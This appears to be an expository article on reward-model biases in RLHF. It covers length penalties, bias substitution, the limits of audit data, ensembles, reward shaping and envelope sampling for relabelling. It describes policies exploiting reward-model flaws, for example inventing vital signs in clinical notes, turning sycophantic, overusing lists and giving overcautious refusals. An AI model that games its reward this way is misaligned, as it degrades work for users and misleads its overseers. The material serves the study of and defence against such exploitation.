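The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the extra calibration error came from the drop in accuracy. The researchers did not measure whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. They also tested only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Across the four heavily penalised runs, the 95 per cent interval for accuracy is wide, from 29 to 52 per cent. At the lighter penalty, most of the changes could be due to chance.

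The reward model had other biases that training could exploit. The paper cites an audit by another team, which found ten traits that this Skywork model rewarded and a language-model judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. The paper also cites Miao and others (2025), who tested a similar length penalty on three other models. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals.

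### Why removing one bias can expose another

Under the formula for the best policy, removing the reward model's credit for one trait has no effect on another if the two are unrelated in the reference policy and the reward model credits each separately. The name "substitution" wrongly suggests that training has a fixed amount of pressure, so that reducing it on one trait must increase it on another.

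Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are long, and 30 per cent of the long answers and 70 per cent of the short ones are confident, so half of all answers are confident. The reward model overrates length and confidence by half a point each. At $\beta=0.25$, the best policy is confident 80 per cent of the time. Removing the length bias exactly raises this to 88 per cent, because long answers are more often hedged and the length bias had partly offset the confidence bias.

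The researchers found a connection of this kind in 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore also encourage endorsement, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

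### Sorting the outcomes

The paper classifies corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The category depends on whether the true reward changed and whether any unwanted trait other than the target changed.

| True reward | Other unwanted traits unchanged | Another unwanted trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
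| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

An overcorrection may occur because the penalty is too large or because the trait was useful to people. To tell these apart, developers can apply a quarter, half or three quarters of the correction. If one of these fractions raises the true reward above its uncorrected level, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing something people value.

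The outcome can also depend on the data developers use to estimate the bias. A correction fitted to human judgements may remove a different amount of credit for length than one fitted to a language model's judgements, and only one may help.

### Why fixed test data cannot certify a repair

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, which the paper calls audit data. Theorem 3.9 proves that no score calculated from audit data can always distinguish a successful repair from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even if the developers know the true reward of every response in the set.

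The proof describes each response by three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the audit data, the three numbers are unrelated and follow bell curves. The proof then applies the same correction with four reference policies, which differ only in how length is correlated with confidence and quality.

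Removing the credit for length lowers the policy's average length and moves everything correlated with it. The average of each other number changes by minus its correlation with length, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the four cases are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
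| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data, reward model and correction are identical in all four cases, so every score calculated from them is too. Adding more responses or traits to the audit does not help, because the missing information is about the reference policy.

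The paper labels this case harmful substitution even though confidence falls, because its definition covers either an increase or a decrease in another unwanted trait. If the correlation between length and confidence had the opposite sign, confidence would rise instead, and the proof would still hold.

The theorem shows that audit scores can fail completely, but not that they usually do. In one study the paper cites, a reward model's benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy performance under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. The proof also assumes that the audit data doesn't come from the reference policy. If it does, and $\beta$ is known, developers can weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and estimate what the best policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the best policy often gives responses that the reference policy rarely gives, which is also when a bias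 does the most damage.

Theorem 3.10 shows that testing the optimised policies is enough. Developers measure the average true reward and each unwanted trait under both policies, then look up the outcome in the table. The theorem follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes, and it assumes that developers can measure the true reward and have listed every unwanted trait. In practice, they can show only that the traits they measured did not change. The researchers recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using two reference policies from different model families. Best-of-n or a short training run is enough for the test.

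### How published repairs hold up

The same paper surveys 30 published works on correcting reward or preference biases. None reports enough evidence to establish a successful repair. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the survey paper's own tests. Twelve reported better policies but did not check a full list of other traits. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the policy's true reward. The survey mostly found missing measurements, so many of these methods may work well.

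The paper's tests compared two ways to remove length bias from five reward models. Each reward model selected the highest-scoring of 64 answers from a small Llama model. A method by Huang and others (2025) fits a curve to the relationship between score and length across all answers, then subtracts it. On a set of general instructions, this cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04.

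But best-of-n compares only answers to the *same* prompt. Within prompts, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The chosen answers got worse with two of the reward models, better with two, and stayed about the same with the fifth. On school mathematics, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. The fitted curve had not separated the credit that a reward model gives to longer answers from the fact that some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores.

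The other method, by Fein and others, compares long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates them, and removes it. This weakened the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models on general instructions. The chosen answers improved for four of them, winning 51.5 to 54.4 per cent of comparisons with the uncorrected choices. For the fifth, which already gave slightly higher scores to shorter answers before the correction, they won only 46.2 per cent.

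### Ensembles and pessimism

Some methods try to prevent exploitation without identifying a specific bias. One is to use an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that score the same response. Developers can use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A response that exploits a flaw in only one model then gets a low score.

Suppose one of five reward models overrates lists by half a point and the other four are accurate. The average score for a list is then 0.1 points too high, and the five scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average underrates lists by 0.1 points, while taking the lowest score removes the bias.

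Now suppose all five overrate lists by half a point. Member $i$'s score is

$$r_i(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,y\text{ contains a list}\,]+e_i(x,y)$$

where $e_i$ is that member's own error. The offset appears in every score, so it cancels when we subtract one member's score from another's. It therefore adds nothing to the disagreement, and both the average and the lowest score keep the full half point. Such shared biases are likely when the members train on the same comparisons or start from the same language model.

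Eisenstein and others tested ensembles of reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2024). According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, a language-model judge rated answers chosen by an ensemble significantly higher than those chosen by a single reward model. But the ensembles still shared some biases, such as a preference for longer summaries.

*Pessimistic* reward models, which lower uncertain scores, help with unfamiliar responses, but a bias in the training data can produce scores with little uncertainty. In the earlier example, lists earn an undeserved 0.41 points because they tend to accompany right answers. Subtracting twice the random error removes nearly all of that credit after 100 comparisons, but leaves 0.37 points after 10,000. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore makes pessimism less effective against this bias.

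A related approach trains the policy against the worst reward function consistent with what developers know. The survey includes a 2026 method of this kind by Zixuan Liu, Sun and Zheng, but classifies its effect as undetermined because the published results don't isolate a gain in true reward.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping applies a nonlinear function to the reward model's score before using it in training. One option is to replace the score with the Bradley-Terry probability that the response beats a typical response from the reference policy. This probability can't exceed 1, so a few enormous scores can't dominate training.

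However, a curve that always rises keeps responses in the same order, so an overrated response that scored highest before shaping still scores highest afterwards. In the condolence-letter example, the bulleted list leads the warm letter by half a point, and the warm letter leads the curt note by one. Shaping the scores around the reference policy's average shrinks these leads to about 0.10 and 0.24. The list's lead shrinks slightly more proportionally, so the highest true reward that any $\beta$ can reach rises from 0.79 to 0.82. As the KL penalty weakens beyond that point, the true reward still falls to zero.

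Reward shaping is better suited to rare, extreme errors than to a modest offset. The survey classes the effect of one shaping method (Fu et al., 2025) as undetermined.

### Choosing which outputs to relabel

According to Dandapanthula and colleagues, the usual defence against over-optimisation is to collect new human comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model between rounds of training. If the policy has started putting everything in bullets, the new comparisons will include many unnecessary lists, and labellers can mark them down. This works only if the labellers don't share the bias. It is also expensive, because every round needs new labels and another training run.

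Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which outputs experts should label before the final training run when they can label only a few. Typical outputs from the base model are a poor choice if the reward model overrates only rare ones. If one output in a thousand is overrated, a sample of eight has less than a 1 per cent chance of including any.

Their Theorem 1 shows what a good sample needs. Suppose the labelled outputs come from a distribution $q$, and developers use the labels to turn the judge's score into a corrected reward $r$. Then

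$$\text{shortfall}\;\leq\;\frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{q}\big(r-r^*\big)$$

The shortfall is how far the trained policy falls below the best possible value of the true objective, including the KL penalty. The variance measures the error that remains on outputs like the labelled ones. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio of an output's probability under any policy that training might produce to its probability under $q$. If an output has a probability of 0.001 under $q$ but could reach 0.9 after training, $C$ is at least 900, and even a small remaining error may be dangerous.

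*Envelope sampling* chooses $q$ to make the worst-case $C$ as small as possible. For each output, it takes the highest probability the output could reach under any plausible reward, then rescales these values so that they add up to one. "Plausible" means within a set distance of the current judge, an assumption the researchers admit developers usually can't verify. To sample from the envelope, developers first train a policy on the uncorrected judge, then draw outputs from it and keep rarer ones more often than common ones.

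Labelling only what that policy produces would reveal mainly the worst bias. Suppose two equally rare and equally bad habits receive undeserved credit of 1.5 and 1.2 points. At $\beta=0.05$, the habit with more credit appears about 400 times as often in the policy's outputs, so a small sample will probably miss the other. Once developers correct the common habit, the policy can switch to the one they missed. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the extra weight on rarer outputs was necessary when the judge overrated several bad outputs by different amounts.

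In the trivia experiment described earlier, optimising against the sycophantic judge raised the error rate to 37.7 per cent. The rate was still above 33 per cent with 256 labels on answers drawn from the base model, but 2.1 per cent, lower than before training, when the same number of labels came from the envelope. Labelling every answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base model.

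This task was somewhat favourable to the method because it had only 116 possible answers, so a developer could have listed them all and labelled each one once. Each label also corrected only the answer it was attached to, so the experiment did not test whether a judge can generalise from a few examples.

The clinical-note experiment did test this, because a language model had to revise the auditor's rubric from only eight labelled notes. When those notes came from the base model, the revision failed to stop the policy inventing vital signs, and 19.8 per cent of notes had at least three invented vital signs after training. When the eight notes came from the envelope instead, the share was 1.0 per cent. The quality score was then 0.658, just above the untrained model's, so almost all of the benefit came from avoiding damage. Another language model, not physicians, judged the quality.
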